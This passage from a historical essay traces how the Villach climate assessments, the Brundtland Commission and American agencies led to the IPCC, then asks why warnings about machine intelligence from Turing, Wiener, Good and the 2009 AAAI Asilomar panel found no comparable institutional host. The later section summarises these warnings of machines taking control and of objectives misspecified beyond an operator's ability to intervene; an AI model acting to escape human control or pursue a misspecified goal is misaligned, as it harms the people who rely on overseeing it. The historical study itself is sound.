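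### The Brundtland Commission and Gordon Goodman

The Villach findings also reached the delegates of May 1987 through the World Commission on Environment and Development. The UN General Assembly had created the commission in 1983, under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, to propose ways of dealing with the world's main environmental and development problems. WMO's Congress received an advance briefing on the commission's conclusions, which included a warning that global warming was a major threat to sustainable development.

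Franz found that the commission had drawn its account of climate change almost exclusively from the 1985 conference. Several paragraphs of its report, *Our Common Future*, cite and paraphrase the Villach text. The commission concluded that it was urgent to begin acting despite the uncertainties.

This was largely the work of Gordon Goodman, who ran the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, had taken part in the Villach conference and belonged to the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. He also advised the Brundtland Commission on energy as one of its special advisers. Bert Bolin, Jill Jäger and the American researcher William Clark all said he wrote the climate sections. Franz found no evidence that anyone with primary responsibility for the SCOPE assessment or the Villach conference had communicated with the commission, though she thinks indirect contact was likely.

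Goodman's role is a clear case of personal influence. Apparently nobody at WMO or UNEP had the job of explaining Villach to the commission. If the commission had chosen another energy adviser, it might have relied on a more cautious assessment, such as the US National Research Council's 1983 report.

Once Goodman's text was in the report, it had its own official route to governments. UNEP's Governing Council had the report before it in June 1987, and UNEP's *Proceedings of the Governing Council at its 14th session* (1987) includes the report. The commission then presented its findings to the General Assembly, where the representative of the Maldives helped draw attention to climate change. The report also had a large public readership and was reprinted 12 times by the end of 1989.

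WMO's delegates therefore heard much the same evidence twice, once from the Villach conference and once from a commission of prominent politicians and public figures. Some may have taken the commission's account as independent confirmation, although it added no new science, only political weight.

### From a mechanism to a panel

In the summer of 1987 nobody had settled what an "intergovernmental mechanism" was. American agencies produced several proposals over the following months, and Agrawala admits that much of the process remains obscure. One proposal that resembled the eventual IPCC came from Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office. Döös, a Swedish meteorologist and former director of the World Climate Programme, suggested an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Assessment of Climate Change", modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on the First GARP Global Experiment,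 which he knew from the mid-1970s.

That experiment, later known as the Global Weather Experiment, had depended on national contributions, so it made sense for governments to have their own panel. Döös used the same form for a different task, with governments overseeing a judgement about evidence instead of organising observations. Skodvin writes that no earlier large-scale scientific assessment had involved policymakers to this extent, and calls the choice novel and risky. GARP offered a precedent for the new panel's membership, but not for governments' influence over its conclusions.

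Under the American agencies' proposal, countries that made major contributions to "various aspects" of climate change would send representatives, every region would be adequately represented, and international organisations would attend as observers. The United States never formally sent the proposal to WMO, partly because its permanent representative there resisted the idea. But WMO's staff had followed the drafting closely and could act without an American submission. They discussed the proposal with UNEP and changed it slightly. On 25 March 1988 G. O. P. Obasi, WMO's Secretary-General, wrote to member governments to ask whether they wanted to be represented on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

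WMO could reach every member through its permanent representative, but most of these representatives came from weather services, which did not make energy policy. In Resolution 4 the Executive Council acknowledged that each government alone could choose who would represent it, but recommended someone as senior as possible. It also advised governments to include people who understood science, the environment and policy. Anyone from a weather service should preferably rank as high as the permanent representative, and governments should consider appointing senior advisers too. WMO was trying to use its contacts in weather services to bring in officials from other parts of government.

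The panel's task had also grown. In Resolution 4 the Council asked it to formulate "realistic response strategies" as well as to assess the science and the consequences. Agrawala traces the preference for such a broad assessment partly to N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to WMO who had helped draft the Executive Council's 1987 request. Early in his career Sundararaman had worked on the Climate Impact Assessment Program, a wide-ranging US assessment that he considered the best model. He became the IPCC's secretary in May 1988.

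The IPCC's first session began in Geneva on 9 November 1988, just over three years after the Villach conference. According to UNEP and WMO's *WMO/UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), James P. Bruce, by then WMO's Acting Deputy Secretary-General, formally opened it. Bruce had chaired the experts in 1985. Baker (1989), in *First Session of WMO–UNEP Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, reported that 35 governments were represented and 18 made statements.

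Malta had recently asked the General Assembly for a review that would also cover treaties and possible elements of a climate convention. Sundararaman therefore asked in the background papers whether the panel needed five working groups or three. Tolba told the delegates to consider three, for science, impacts and responses, and most agreed. The legal questions went to the group on responses. Negotiators had agreed in advance that Bolin would chair the panel, with Britain in charge of science, the Soviet Union of impacts and the United States of responses.

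Governments had asked in 1987 for an "ad hoc" mechanism, not a permanent one. When the panel's steering committee, the Bureau, met in February 1989, Bolin had to remind its 15 member countries to plan beyond the 18 months allowed for the first report. The record of that meeting, IPCC (1989), appeared in the World Climate Programme's publication series. The Bureau met in WMO's building, where the heads of the agencies involved in the climate programme were due to meet later that week. Obasi also reminded the Bureau that the General Assembly expected a progress report that autumn, which would bring the work of the panel's experts before almost every government in the world.

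### Why governments wanted control

Skodvin stresses the difference between an international assessment and an intergovernmental one. The Villach conference was international because its participants came from many countries, while the IPCC is intergovernmental because its members are states. Scientists write the IPCC's assessments, but governments nominate those scientists and may consider more than scientific merit.

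Many governments wanted this change because they did not trust conclusions reached without them. UNEP's Peter Usher told Franz that governments considered the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases too narrow and preferred a forum that included their own scientists. Most of the experts at Villach came from developed countries. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment would be worth the effort, Bolin replied, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" Bolin said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their people had played no part.

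Membership did not immediately solve this problem. Obasi and Tolba had seats to offer, but many countries could not afford to fill them. Obasi told the Bureau in 1989 that lack of money, not lack of interest, was a major obstacle to developing countries' full participation.

Governments also had more at stake than with ozone. Replacing CFCs affected a limited group of industries, while serious limits on carbon dioxide might require countries to restructure their energy supply. Usher told Agrawala that "politics caught up with ozone", whereas climate change "was born in politics".

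Skodvin thinks a likely motive for the United States was to gain more control over any discussion of limits on emissions. In 1988 countries had no political body in which to negotiate limits, so they discussed them in the IPCC's group on responses, which had an American chairman. The United States reportedly used this position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. The arrangement may have partly protected the scientists, since governments could have their political arguments in a separate group.

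The intergovernmental design also had advantages for people who wanted action. Jean Ripert, who later chaired the negotiations for the climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. But governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so critics can dismiss the wording as a political bargain. Critics of the Villach report had instead complained that governments had no part in it.

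### Why ICSU was no longer a sponsor

ICSU, the third sponsor of the Villach meetings, did not become a sponsor of the IPCC. Agrawala writes that ICSU was more interested in research than in policy, and that in 1986 it had started a large project, the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, on how the planet as a whole was changing. Agrawala also suggests, more tentatively, that ICSU was an awkward sponsor for a body whose members were states because it was non-governmental.

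UNEP's decision of June 1987 already reflected this division. The Governing Council named ICSU as a partner in the World Climate Programme and in a second World Climate Conference, but mentioned only WMO and UNEP when it discussed the new mechanism.

ICSU's scientists still took part. Bolin had long worked through its committees, and Baker, who wrote the note on the first session, was on its staff in Paris. The IPCC's science group also planned a section on the observations researchers would need in future, and assigned it to representatives of the Geosphere-Biosphere Programme and of the Joint Scientific Committee, which ICSU still ran with WMO.

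## Did the standing machinery make the difference?

The World Climate Programme came before the Villach conference, and the IPCC came three years after it. That order does not prove that one led to the next. The International Science Council, whose predecessor ICSU was one of the sponsors, makes a strong claim for the 1985 meeting, calling it "the spark that lit the fire" and awakened the world's governments. For the programme to deserve the credit, three things have to be true:

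- Without the World Climate Programme, there would have been no Villach meetings.
- The 1985 meeting changed what governments did.
- The change came about through the sponsoring organisations, and not mainly through the press, well-placed individuals or events elsewhere.

The claim fails if any of these is false. Someone who gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, should give all three about a 42 per cent chance (0.75³).

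### Other possible organisers

The United States could have supplied the science, and largely did. Hecht and Tirpak count four major American climate-modelling centres in 1970. By 1984 six federal agencies were spending more than $20 million a year on carbon dioxide and climate, over 25 times WMO's climate budget for 1980.

But American agencies could not agree on what to do about it. In 1983 the National Research Council and the EPA published conflicting reports. The Department of Energy then prepared four more and recommended no policy. A foreign government could have chosen whichever assessment suited it, or ignored them all because they were American.

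Mostafa Tolba and Bert Bolin are more convincing alternatives. UNEP helped pay for a climate conference in 1974, began producing reports on ozone in 1975 and, as Franz notes, had its own ozone programme by 1977. This shows that Tolba could take an atmospheric problem from scientific review to treaty without the World Climate Programme. Bolin was a professor in Stockholm and had an institute where scientists could write the assessment, which ICSU's environment committee published. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls him "the indispensable man" of these years. With UNEP's money, the two could probably have produced the assessment and held a meeting to discuss it.

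WMO did not strictly need the programme either. It had appointed expert panels on climate in the mid-1970s, and its Congress would have met in 1987 anyway. WMO, UNEP and ICSU therefore mattered more than the programme they shared.

The programme's main contribution was probably speed and regularity. WMO and ICSU had taken six years to settle who would control GARP, but the three sponsors held their first Villach meeting in the new programme's first year. They had already agreed how to divide the work, had an office and a publication series, and could plan a second assessment as soon as the first disappointed them.

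Climate scientists without a committed sponsor had a harder time. AIP gives the example of the Climatic Research Unit, which Hubert Lamb founded at the University of East Anglia in 1971. The British government gave it very little, and the unit kept going only by scrambling for grants from private foundations. Climate scientists in many countries also knew only junior officials at home, so they often had a better chance of being heard through the United Nations.

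The programme's effect is hard to separate from that of the people who wanted it. Scientists at a WMO–ICSU workshop in Vienna in 1978 pressed for a permanent climate programme, and a small network of scientists and officials later organised many of the international meetings. If WMO's members had rejected the programme in 1979, the same people would presumably have looked for another way to meet. The Villach series might have started later or had fewer meetings, but something like it would very probably have happened.

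### What moved governments after 1985

The dates do not support the claim that the 1988 Toronto conference led to the decision to create the IPCC, though many accounts treat the years after Villach as a sequence in which each meeting led to the next. Agrawala quotes a 1989 version by Michael Oppenheimer, an atmospheric scientist then at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. According to Oppenheimer, a 1987 workshop at Bellagio, in Italy, provided a basis for the Toronto conference's recommendations, which in turn gave impetus to the IPCC.

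| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | American agencies discuss Tolba's letter and propose an intergovernmental mechanism |
| May–June 1987 | The governing bodies of WMO and UNEP take up the proposal |
| September–October 1987 | Workshop at Villach on the effects of warming |
| November 1987 | Workshop at Bellagio on policy |
| March 1988 | WMO invites governments to join an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
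| June 1988 | Toronto conference, during a heat wave in the United States |
| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |

The 1987 Villach workshop met in the same town as the earlier series but was not part of it. Fifty scientists and technical experts from 11 countries discussed how warming would affect different regions. A smaller group, including officials and environmental campaigners, then met at Bellagio to consider policy. They largely accepted the scientific findings of 1985 and asked how much change ecosystems and societies could tolerate.

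They proposed limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade, based mainly on how quickly tree species could migrate, and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. To keep within the temperature limit, the world might have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66 per cent. Agrawala objects that even ten years later there was little scientific basis for a single threshold covering so many natural and social systems. Deciding what counts as tolerable was also a value judgement, which scientists had no special authority to make.

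The Toronto conference attracted 341 delegates from 46 countries. In May 1986, at a hearing of the Brundtland Commission, Canada's environment minister had offered to host it, partly because Canada wanted a leading role on the global environment. The delegates called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from the 1988 level by 2005. Franz found several explanations for the figure. The working group on energy calculated that greater efficiency could achieve half the cut and cleaner sources of energy the other half. Some participants, however, said campaigners had pushed for the target. Others saw it as a compromise between the scientists' figure, which they remembered as 60 per cent, and almost no cut.

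In any case, no government had to meet the target. By 2005 world emissions were more than a third above the 1988 level, according to the American Institute of Physics, which put them at least two-thirds above the target (1.33 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.67).

The weather brought the conference much more attention than its organisers could have expected. The American Upper Midwest was having its worst drought in 50 years. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was due to greenhouse gases rather than chance. The climatologist Stephen Schneider recalled that so many reporters came to Toronto that the conference had to add press rooms. In September Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called global warming a key issue in a speech to the Royal Society.

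The publicity of 1988 came about a year after WMO and UNEP had asked for an intergovernmental mechanism, and after WMO had sent out its invitations, so it cannot explain the decision to set up the panel. It probably did make governments take the first session more seriously. The two workshops took place between the request and the invitations, so they could have influenced the panel's design but not the request.

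Oppenheimer's later account, *How the IPCC Got Started*, makes the American motive less straightforward. He reports that Bill Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him some years afterwards that the activities of Oppenheimer's group had played a significant part in winning American support for the IPCC. Washington wanted, among other things, to keep the activists from controlling the policy agenda.

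This fits Agrawala's dates if officials were reacting partly to what the group might do next. The scientists began planning their workshops at a 1986 meeting, and the American government had to keep supporting the panel throughout 1987 and 1988. But Oppenheimer is recalling a private letter about the importance of his own group, so the evidence is not strong.

The link between the 1985 meeting and governments is much better documented. Hecht and Tirpak write that UNEP's campaign for a convention, which included Tolba's letter to Washington, "specifically triggered" the development of the IPCC. Tolba might have written anyway, since UNEP's plans already included a convention, but without the meeting he would have had no recent statement from 89 experts to support him, and the Department of Energy would have had no Villach report to object to. That objection helped produce a panel in which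 government officials took part.

The conference influenced governments, but partly by provoking opposition. Its participants had asked governments to take warming into account in their policies, and governments responded with another assessment. Franz adds that the later policy debate had little in common with the Villach conclusions. The news about methane and other gases had made the problem seem urgent, but politicians soon went back to arguing about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. Cattle ranchers and rice farmers, whose industries produce methane, did not become part of the debate.

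In an annotated bibliography on climate governance, Allan gives more credit to American politics, arguing that climate became a political issue in the 1980s only because scientists found members of Congress willing to take it up. Congress did act on its own. In 1986 it asked the EPA to study the effects of warming and possible responses, and a 1987 law directed the EPA and the State Department to develop policy options. This pressure may have made the administration more willing to propose something, but it does not explain why the administration proposed an international panel, which makes more sense as a reply to Tolba.

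Political scientists have often used the IPCC as an example of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who identify a problem and persuade governments to address it. Hughes (2024) points out that studies of other environmental issues challenge the idea that scientists are central to making treaties. The evidence from 1985–88 also suggests that their role was more limited. The experts started an exchange that led to a new panel, but others decided what sort of panel it would be.

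### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

WMO, UNEP and ICSU also sponsored a body that failed, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. They set it up in July 1986, and each nominated two of its six members. The members were Bolin, Gordon Goodman, Ken Hare, G. Golitsyn, M. Kassas and Syukuro Manabe, whose climate model had given the highest warming estimate at Geneva in 1979. Agrawala considers their credentials impeccable.

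The group had no budget and a vague task. It did not have to report to national governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the three organisations' heads. Bolin later said he had been very ambivalent about the work because the group had "no money and no muscle".

Goodman got money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, for the two workshops of 1987. The workshops officially belonged to the group, but many of its members were too busy to have much control over them. The group also relied on a few private foundations and outspoken environmentalists, which made its advice look partisan.

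The group's third meeting ended in Toronto on 2 July 1988, just after the conference there. All Our Yesterdays' *July 2, 1988* (2026) quotes a later article by Agrawala that calls Toronto "the beginning of the end" for the group, because many members who were already doing little dropped out. The group last met in 1990, during the Second World Climate Conference. Its recommendations appeared in four volumes that year, but the IPCC's first report attracted far more attention.

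In November 1990 James Dooge, who had represented ICSU at Villach, asked WMO either to abolish the group or to give it proper funding and a clear role. WMO did not reply. "It was death by starvation", Dooge said, according to the same article, which is quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *November 3, 1990* (2023).

Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe the group as small, underfunded and arguably too distant from the policy process to be effective. This suggests that a sponsor's name is not enough without money and a route to governments. However, the IPCC differed from the group in several ways at once. Its members were states, it reported to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP, and it had strong American support. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

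The timing weakens the comparison further. American agencies were discussing an intergovernmental assessment in the same year that the sponsors set up the group, and WMO and UNEP were asking for a different body less than a year after the group was created. The International Science Council explains that policymakers wanted a body under the direct control of government appointees. Governments might therefore have distrusted the group's reports even if a larger budget had made them better. The sponsors also had less reason to fund the group once they were preparing the IPCC, so its lack of money may have been partly a result of its failure.

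WMO's panel of eight climate experts in the mid-1970s helps separate some of these explanations. It had no government delegations either, but it had to report to WMO's Executive Committee, which adopted a statement based on its findings. A small expert group could therefore influence WMO if it had to report to a body within the organisation.

But that panel mainly recommended research and better use of weather records, which weather services were glad to support. The advisory group was dealing with fossil fuels, so requiring it to report might have brought its findings before the delegates without persuading any government to accept the cost of acting on them.

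Oppenheimer suggests that the group's main accomplishment may have been to give official cover to the more activist scientists who organised the workshops and helped to plan Toronto. Jill Jäger, one of those scientists, wrote the background paper that the Toronto working groups started from. In this case the sponsors' authority helped experts to reach campaigners, journalists and politicians directly. This second path from Villach to public debate did not depend on any decision by WMO's Congress or UNEP's Governing Council.

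### A convention in 1985, or an earlier panel

Agrawala also considers whether governments could have skipped the new assessment and negotiated a climate convention immediately after Villach. The climate evidence was arguably at least as strong as the ozone evidence when governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It was probably much stronger than the acid rain evidence had been in 1979, when European and other countries agreed a convention on cross-border air pollution. Even a framework without emission limits could have been a start.

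Agrawala gives a political explanation for why this did not happen. In both earlier cases, influential governments wanted an agreement before the negotiations began. No such coalition existed for climate in 1985, and the sponsors of the Villach conference could not create one by presenting a report to governments.

The IPCC seems to have helped governments reach the climate convention of 1992. Jean Ripert told Agrawala that they would "definitely not" have reached it without the panel. Ripert had chaired both an IPCC committee and the convention negotiations, so he knew the process well but was not a detached judge of it.

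Agrawala also asks whether governments could have created an intergovernmental panel sooner. He thinks the science was too sketchy in 1974 and 1975, and that by 1979 the evidence was enough to interest governments but not to alarm them. The earliest opportunity came directly after Villach in 1985. With hindsight, the sponsors could have skipped the advisory group and gone straight to an intergovernmental panel, although Agrawala credits them with correcting the mistake unusually quickly.

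The argument about 1979 is open to doubt. Franz's comparison shows that estimates of warming hardly changed between then and 1985, so weak evidence can be only part of the explanation. Robert White had already told the Geneva conference that countries needed a way to produce assessments that all nations would accept. Governments could have set up a panel to examine uncertain evidence, since that is much of what an assessment is for. But in 1979 they had no pressing reason to pay for one and send senior people to it. The Villach report and Tolba's letter supplied that reason, at least in Washington.

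### Research as a substitute for action

The programme may also have delayed action by turning concern about climate into requests for more research. The experts at Geneva in 1979 and at Villach in 1980 and 1983 all asked for further study, and the programme's research committee existed to plan it. Scientists met to agree on priorities for the next five or ten years, then cited that international consensus when they asked their governments for money. A government could agree to this without spending much or upsetting its energy industry.

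Scientists working internationally were also cautious by habit. According to AIP, journalists asked a leader of one SCOPE study what governments should do. "They should read the report," he said, and when asked what should come next, he said they should read it again.

Opponents of climate policy later used the need for more research as an argument for waiting. The Marshall Institute, a Washington group, issued a report saying that no policy response was justified because computer models were inaccurate, and that more money for modelling would provide answers in three to five years. Hecht and Tirpak say that the report was widely read in the White House, though other scientists criticised its timetable as unrealistic. The Villach assessments support the critics, because the estimated range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was no narrower in 1985 than in 1979.

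But the programme could have delayed action only if governments had otherwise been ready to act, and there is little sign that they were. In the last days of the Carter administration, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality published a report arguing that people should accept responsibility for the carbon dioxide problem. The incoming Reagan administration did not make climate a priority and rejected a broader environmental plan the council had prepared with the State Department. The National Research Council's advice to study the problem further came from a national committee, not from the World Climate Programme. And in 1985 the programme's own sponsors asked the experts for policy recommendations.

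The political scientist Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen makes a sharper criticism in a two-part article of 1994, arguing that the scientific bodies advising governments acted mainly as a lobby for their own research, especially computer models of the whole planet and new sources of energy. In a passage that Franz quotes, she attributes the success of 1985 to "a formidable alliance of experienced research managers and influential institutions". In her view, researchers benefit from public concern because it makes their work relevant and attracts funding. They lose that advantage once regulation or new technology deals with the problem, so they have little reason to give clear advice that would end the problem.

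Climate researchers certainly benefited from the issue. Hecht and Tirpak report that American federal spending on it grew from about $20 million a year in 1984 to more than $1.5 billion in 1994. The American Institute of Physics's history acknowledges that scientists like to see their own field as vital, and that officials like larger budgets and wider powers. People who stand to gain from a response are likely to accept evidence for it more readily.

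However, a gain does not prove a motive. Shackley and Skodvin (1995), in *IPCC gazing and the interpretative social sciences*, dispute the claim that researchers took part in the IPCC mainly to obtain more funds, and put more emphasis on negotiation between groups and at different levels within the panel. This fits how the IPCC began, since American agencies, UNEP, WMO and scientists all wanted an assessment for different reasons. Research managers were only one party, and they did not decide the panel's membership or rules.

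The advice of 1985–87 is also hard to explain as a bid for grants. The Villach experts asked for research money, but they also raised the possibility of a convention, and the Bellagio group discussed cutting emissions by two-thirds. We would expect vaguer advice under Boehmer-Christiansen's theory.

Self-interest would not make the findings wrong. The Charney panel, the EPA and the Villach experts had sponsors with different interests, yet all three gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Boehmer-Christiansen's account is also compatible with the standing machinery having mattered. If research managers succeeded in 1985 because influential institutions backed them, those institutions made a difference, whatever the managers' reasons for using them.

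## What warnings about machine intelligence had instead

The first warnings about machine intelligence came from Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965. Turing's came a few years before the carbon dioxide record on Mauna Loa began. All three were eminent mathematicians, and each spoke only for himself. No sponsor had asked them to study the question or was waiting for an answer.

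### Three warnings by individuals

Turing, who had worked out the theory of the modern computer before the war, gave a talk in Manchester called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that a machine could learn from experience and that thinking machines would soon overtake people. He said they would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a people destroy their machines because they fear this outcome. In a radio talk the same year, Turing guessed that the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years. The Manchester talk was still unpublished when he died in 1954.

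Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a more detailed argument. Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His main example was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how it valued each position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener took this as proof that a machine could go beyond its designer's understanding.

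The danger came from speed, because people might in principle understand everything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. An off switch would not be enough, because the operator also had to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs. If people could not intervene in time, they had to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine was what they really wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

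Wiener had a better platform than Turing. His article appeared in *Science*, and he had first given it as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But he ended by asking scientists to imagine where new powers might lead. He did not propose a research programme, a further meeting or any step a government could take.

Good had been a wartime code-breaker with Turing. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

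The warning is in that last condition. Most of the essay is about how to build the machine, and Good began by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good traced the text to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, one at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles and the other at an engineers' meeting.

Climate scientists were not much more forceful at the time. But the American warning about fossil fuels in 1965, the year of Good's essay, appeared in a report for the President, and an official who read it would have known which agencies to ask for more information.

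### Organisations that might have taken up the question

The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) was founded in 1960, the year of Wiener's article, and grew out of a UNESCO conference in Paris. Its members are national computing societies, so it resembled ICSU more than WMO, and no ministry had to answer anything it published. IFIP could bring together specialists from both sides of the Cold War, and its technical committees continued from one congress to the next. In the 1970s it added a committee on computers and society, which dealt with subjects such as employment and privacy.

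The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), in Rome, was closer to WMO in form because its members were states. It began as the International Computation Centre. Governments drew up the centre's convention in 1951 so that scientists in several countries could share computers, which were then very scarce. Computers spread faster than the centre grew, and in 1974 it became the IBI and took on the task of helping governments plan their use of computing. Most of its members were developing countries. It held conferences on national policy and on the movement of data across borders, and closed in 1988, the year the IPCC first met.

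A warning could have reached an assembly of governments through the IBI. But the United States and Britain, where much of the early research on artificial intelligence (AI) took place, never joined, so the member governments would have been discussing laboratories that were mostly in other countries.

AI researchers had their own society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979 under a slightly different name. It could choose experts and publish their conclusions, and did so in 2008. Its members were individual researchers, and it had no formal connection with any government.

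People who thought the danger serious set up their own institutes. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. They employed people to work on the question full time, which none of the computing bodies did. They depended heavily on private donors, as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases had for its workshops. Because their founders already believed in the danger, the institutes were also poorly placed to persuade doubters that their assessments were impartial.

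| Host | Sponsor | Budget | Route to governments | Continuing research programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Climate Programme, from 1979 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | WMO's members paid compulsory contributions; UNEP and ICSU added money | WMO's Congress and Executive Committee; UNEP's Governing Council | Yes, under the Joint Scientific Committee |
| IFIP, from 1960 | National computing societies | Members' dues and conference income | No regular procedure | Committees and conferences, but no common research plan |
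| IBI, 1974–88 | Member states | Members' contributions | Its own assembly, without the United States or Britain | Advice and training on computing policy |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | A scientific society | For a single study | None | None |
| Private institutes, from 2000 | Each institute, for its own meetings | Mostly gifts and grants | Publicity and personal contacts | Yes, but small and separate |

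None of these hosts could do everything the World Climate Programme did, but neither could WMO, UNEP or ICSU alone. ICSU had the academic scientists and WMO had the states, and they had to negotiate for years before they could run GARP together. IFIP and the IBI coexisted for 14 years with a similar division of strengths, and could have tried the same kind of joint arrangement if enough of their members had been worried about intelligent machines. So the table shows that the warnings had no adequate host, but not whether that was why they had so little effect.

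### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The nearest equivalent to a Villach meeting took place at Asilomar, in California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, had commissioned a study of AI's long-term future the year before, and he chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the study's members to consider the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties, and whether guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems would be worthwhile. The sponsors of the 1985 Villach meeting had also included policy in their question.

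The panel's 25 members, all well-known researchers, worked by email and telephone for several months before the two-day meeting. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes a group photograph showing 19 of them. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments.

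The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), stress in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* how different the two occasions were. The biologists had faced a sudden new ability and needed to act quickly, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

The members divided into three groups. The first dealt with the pace of progress and the loss of control, and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Members expressed "overall skepticism" about an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could estimate how likely the different versions were. The group also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were improbable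 and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The other groups considered nearer-term problems. One recommended work on privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning, and on the handover of control between people and computers. Its members also foresaw malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them, and advised starting on defences before anyone built it. The third group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and how people would respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

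The findings went mainly to other researchers and the press. According to the programme of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference, six members presented the highlights in a one-hour session in Pasadena on 15 July. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the first group had concluded. The chairs' report followed in August. They called it an interim report and explained that the final one had not yet appeared. It was still the interim version when a publisher reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

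A commentary printed with the 2012 version rejects the comparison with climate change. It argues that talk of a "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human understanding, is only partly about avoiding disaster, and that people would join the effort mostly for happy reasons, so nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness for help". The argument has some merit, since no one burns coal for the sake of the carbon dioxide, whereas many people want more intelligent machines. But although this explains why the research would attract money, it doesn't explain why the research would be safe.

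Even if AAAI had been a body of states like WMO, its delegates would have received a reassuring report from the field's leading experts, not a warning. WMO's panel of the mid-1970s and the first Villach meeting had also been cautious, but their sponsors came back to the subject, while AAAI's study had no second stage.

That mattered because opinion soon changed. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Nobody at AAAI had the job of reconvening the 25 members to ask what they now thought.

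Horvitz had already seen this weakness. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum on how the Asilomar study led to a longer one, he explains that many of the questions "would not be easy to address in a single setting" (Horvitz, 2014). He proposed a century-long programme and decided that a university would be the most stable host. Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014. A standing committee with rotating members would appoint a study panel every five years, call special studies in between and keep a public archive. Horvitz listed loss of control among some 18 subjects, and thought people's anxieties needed an answer even if they proved unwarranted.

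The Stanford study had a sponsor, private money and a continuing mandate, but its reports had no set route to governments. Basing such work at a university was also open to question, since Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, after 19 years, following a long dispute between the institute and the philosophy faculty it belonged to.

### A cause or a symptom

The simplest explanation for why warnings about machine intelligence had no such organisation is that few people with power or expertise wanted one. The climate partnership, by contrast, grew out of the forecasting work of weather services, which governments had long before they worried about carbon dioxide. Those services needed one another's observations every day, and a country that shared its barometer readings lost nothing and received everyone else's in return.

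Governments also paid for AI research, often through their defence departments, but they had no comparable reason to pool it. They hoped for a military or commercial advantage, and sharing results with rivals would have reduced it. AI had no network of national offices whose directors met every four years and could add machine intelligence to their agenda. Anyone who wanted a permanent international body would have had to persuade governments to pay for it because of the danger alone. WMO never had to do that for climate, because its members could support the programme to help farming and water supply.

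Climate scientists could also measure their problem. By 1979 they had 20 years of readings from Mauna Loa, and they had agreed to express the expected effect as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Early AI researchers had measurements too, but only of particular skills. Some of Wiener's friends expected a machine to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years, and they were right, since a program reached a master's rating in the United States in 1983. But the program could only play chess, so its rating was little evidence of whether machines were any closer to taking control.

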